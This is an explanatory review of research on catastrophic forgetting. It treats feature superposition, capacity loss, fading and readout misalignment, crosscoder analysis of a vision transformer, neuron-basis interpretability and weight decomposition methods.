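A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ perpendicular directions. It can represent more than $m$ features if their directions are only roughly perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When most features were present at once, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it stored more of them, with some interference between them.

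Suppose three features point 120° apart in two dimensions, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A unit in the next layer has one weight for each coordinate. Raising its first weight by 0.1 raises its response to the first feature by 0.1 and lowers its response to each of the others by 0.05. That weight's contribution to forgetting combines its effects on all three features, which may partly cancel.

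A weight can serve several features even without superposition. For example, two perpendicular features at (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) share both weights because neither lines up with a coordinate axis. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point about neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Here too, the division of forgetting among weights depends on the choice of coordinates.

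### Overlap, fading and misalignment

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as changes in the direction and length of feature vectors. They measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes feature $i$ itself. The capacity is 1 if the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 if its vector has shrunk to nothing.

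For two features of length 1 that are 60° apart, $\phi_1\cdot\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_1\cdot\phi_2 = 0.5$, so each has a capacity of $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$. Changing the angle or the length gives these results:

| Angle between features | Length of feature 1 | Length of feature 2 | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
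| 30° | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A feature loses capacity through overlap when its vector turns towards another feature's vector. It loses capacity through fading when its vector shrinks, but only if it already overlaps with other features. It can also lose capacity when an overlapping feature grows.

Misalignment is a mismatch between a feature and the later layers that use it. Masip and colleagues model those layers as a readout vector $r_i$, chosen so that $r_i\cdot a(x) \approx f_i(x)$. If a feature's vector turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while its readout stays at (1, 0), the reading drops to zero. The feature still has its full capacity, and moving the readout to (0, 1) fully restores the reading.

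Realigning the readout repairs misalignment. Later layers can also repair a loss of capacity in a layer that has enough dimensions for its features, although Masip and colleagues say they can't. In the 60° example, a readout of (1, −0.58) responds to the first feature and ignores the second. Recovering every feature exactly with linear readouts is impossible only when a layer has more features than dimensions.

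Palit and colleagues recovered most of the old facts by applying a fixed correction to the answer scores, so the common shift they found is closer to misalignment than to lost capacity.

### A toy model with known features

The features of a real network are unknown, so Masip and colleagues first analysed a toy model that receives the feature activations as its input. It adds up the feature vectors, weighted by their activations, and applies a readout $w$ to predict $\hat y = w\cdot\sum_j f_j\phi_j$. Each task has its own readout, and training adjusts both the readout and the feature vectors to reduce the squared error.

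Three quantities determine how a feature vector moves during new-task training:

- The co-activation $S_{ij}$ is the average of $f_if_j$ over the new task's data, which is large when features $i$ and $j$ are often strong together.
- The contribution $\beta_i$ is the average of $y f_i$ over the same data, which measures how well feature $i$ predicts the label $y$.
- The alignment $\gamma_i = w\cdot\phi_i$ measures how strongly the new readout relies on feature $i$.

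With learning rate $\eta$, the average gradient step is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j S_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w .$$

The bracket is the average of the prediction error $\hat y - y$ multiplied by $f_i$. The feature's vector moves against the readout if predictions are too high when the feature is present, and towards it if they are too low. The readout also moves along a weighted sum of the feature vectors.

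Suppose only one feature is ever active, always with a strength of 1, and the new readout has an alignment of 1 with it. The model then predicts 1. If the correct label is 1, the bracket is zero and the feature vector doesn't change. If the label is 0, the bracket is 1, and if the label is −1, it is 2.

The best case is a new task that uses none of the old features. The old features' co-activations and contributions are then zero, so the formula leaves their vectors unchanged, though weight decay would still shrink them. The formula gives the largest steps when the new task uses the same features in conflicting roles, such as when a feature that indicated a positive label now indicates a negative one.

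Masip and colleagues tested these predictions on a sequence of five tasks, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and five readouts per task. Each feature was absent from 90% of the examples. As predicted, tasks with separate features caused almost no forgetting.

When the tasks shared all their features, the model lost 33% of its old-task performance if the features had opposite roles and 36%, the worst result, if the old features were uninformative for the new task. Masip and colleagues explain that nothing in training favors preserving a feature that is active but useless.

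The model's performance fell by 21% even when the shared features had identical roles. Their vectors had grown by over 40%, so the old readouts, which fitted the shorter vectors, gave the wrong values. Almost none of this loss remained when the researchers measured it with a probe.

When the roles were opposite, by contrast, probe performance fell by 16% even though the feature vectors had grown and gained capacity. Masip and colleagues suggest that the new task rearranged the overlaps between features. An old readout may have relied on interference from two features cancelling out, and perhaps no linear readout can restore that arrangement. High capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that the old task is recoverable.

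Adding readouts increased forgetting when tasks shared features. Each readout moves feature vectors only along its own direction, so $p$ readouts leave at least $m-p$ of the $m$ dimensions unchanged. With five new readouts per task, the four later tasks could together change all 20 dimensions.

Depth was more damaging. Masip and colleagues added linear layers below the readouts, which gave the model no new abilities but destroyed most of the capacity of shared features. Even tasks with separate features now caused some forgetting. In a two-layer version, the vector of feature $i$ is $W_2$ times the $i$-th column of $W_1$. A new task that doesn't use the feature doesn't change that column, but it still changes $W_2$, which multiplies every feature's column.

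If old and new classes share one output layer, as in class-incremental learning, the update has an extra term that pushes features active on new examples away from the readouts of old classes. With the usual classification loss, this push fades once the model assigns the old classes very low probability on the new examples.

### A vision transformer on split CIFAR-10

To apply these ideas to a real network, Masip and colleagues had to estimate its features. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Each number represents the strength of one feature, and the decoder has a vector for each feature.

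A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for several versions of a network at once. If $a^t(x)$ is the activation vector after task $t$, then

$$f(x) = g\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\,a^t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^t(x) = W^t_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^t ,$$

where $g$ keeps only the strongest features. All versions share the list $f(x)$, but each has its own decoder. Column $i$ of $W^t_{\text{dec}}$ is therefore an estimate of feature $i$'s vector after task $t$, and comparing the columns shows how the vector changed.

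The network was a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It had six layers and 128-dimensional activations. It learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each, with a separate output layer per task. The crosscoder had 192 features and allowed six to be active at a time. For each task, Masip and colleagues followed the five features with the highest product of contribution and alignment.

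In the last layer, the old features' vectors shrank and their alignment with the old readouts fell, but the overlap between features stayed about the same. The old features stayed active on new images, but their contributions changed, as in the toy model's harmful cases. Many appeared to detect backgrounds such as asphalt or grass. The second task was an exception because the old features' vectors grew while the network learned it. The first task used dogs and trucks and the second used cats and cars, so the two probably shared useful features.

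To separate fading from misalignment, Masip and colleagues built a new output layer for each old task from the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. This should have restored accuracy if misalignment were the only problem, but it did so only for the first task and barely helped the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

This test is indirect. The new output layers used the crosscoder's estimates of the feature vectors, so they could also have failed because those estimates were poor. Fading alone doesn't explain wrong answers, because shrinking all the activations by the same factor wouldn't change which class scored higher, ignoring any bias terms. The old features probably became weak relative to those serving newer tasks.

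When the researchers repeated the experiment with one output layer for all ten classes, the old feature vectors shrank less and overlapped more.

In the two earlier layers examined, features gained capacity and their vectors grew. This may be compatible with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that lower layers stay stable, because their similarity measure ignores changes in overall scale.

Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary because the experiment was small. They also warn that sparse autoencoders can find different features when trained from different random starting points, and can split one feature into several. They trained a separate crosscoder for each of four networks but have not tested how much their conclusions depend on variation in the crosscoder.

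The assumption that features are directions is also in doubt. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to the activations at four different strengths. If a vector's length can change what it represents, a shrunken feature vector isn't necessarily a weaker version of the same feature.

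### Neurons as units

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that a neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Several studies from 2026 dispute this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. By this count, roughly 90% of cases in the language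 model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the answer "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

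The number of neurons involved may still be very large. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised MLP blocks of one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

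A neuron's individual weights may each have several jobs even if the neuron has only one. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the vectors passed between a transformer's layers but not in the neurons. Each incoming weight of a neuron multiplies one coordinate of such a vector, and that coordinate can carry parts of many features.

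A study of forgetting could therefore add up the contributions of all the weights entering and leaving a neuron. Neurons are less arbitrary units than most directions because an MLP layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons before that step would generally change what the network computes.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have divided catastrophic forgetting among neurons in this way. The closest work is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which compares each neuron before and after fine-tuning. It studies models trained to lose hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and finds that most of the methods tested seem to hide this knowledge instead of removing it. But these methods are designed to suppress particular knowledge, whereas catastrophic forgetting is a side effect of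 learning something else.

### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves into parts that each do one job. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, used parts as large as the whole network and required too much computation for all but tiny models. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, from the same year, reduced the computation by dividing each weight matrix into rank-one pieces.

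Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each matrix approximately as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

which resembles a singular value decomposition but can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, to allow for superposition.

Training makes the pieces add up to the original weights while keeping the number needed for any one input as small as possible. The output must also stay almost the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is wholly or partly removed. The earlier method tested random combinations, and Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the combinations that change the output most. As a demonstration, they edited pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

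Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, divide weights by concept instead, using a formula that needs no training. For one layer with weights $W$, the part assigned to a concept is

$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+\,(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger},$$

where $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ sum the products of the layer's input coordinates over examples of the concept and over all other examples, and $\dagger$ is a generalised inverse. In the simplest case, if examples of cats account for three quarters of the squared activation along some direction, the cat part receives three quarters of the weights' effect along it. Subtracting one class's part from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 made it lose that class and left the other nine largely intact.

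No one appears to have used any of these decompositions to study catastrophic forgetting. Kwon and colleagues tested theirs by deliberately erasing concepts, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports edits only to simple memorised sequences.

A researcher could decompose the old network into a few thousand pieces and measure how training on the new task changed each one. But a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix can change in a million independent ways, so the pieces would capture only some of the changes, and the forgetting might come from the rest.

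The formula from Kwon and colleagues avoids this problem because it also works on a weight change. With old-task examples as the concept and new-task examples as the rest, it would pick out the part of the change that acts mainly on old inputs. Researchers could then subtract that part and test the old task again. This reversal test would target old inputs directly, but it would need stored examples from both tasks.
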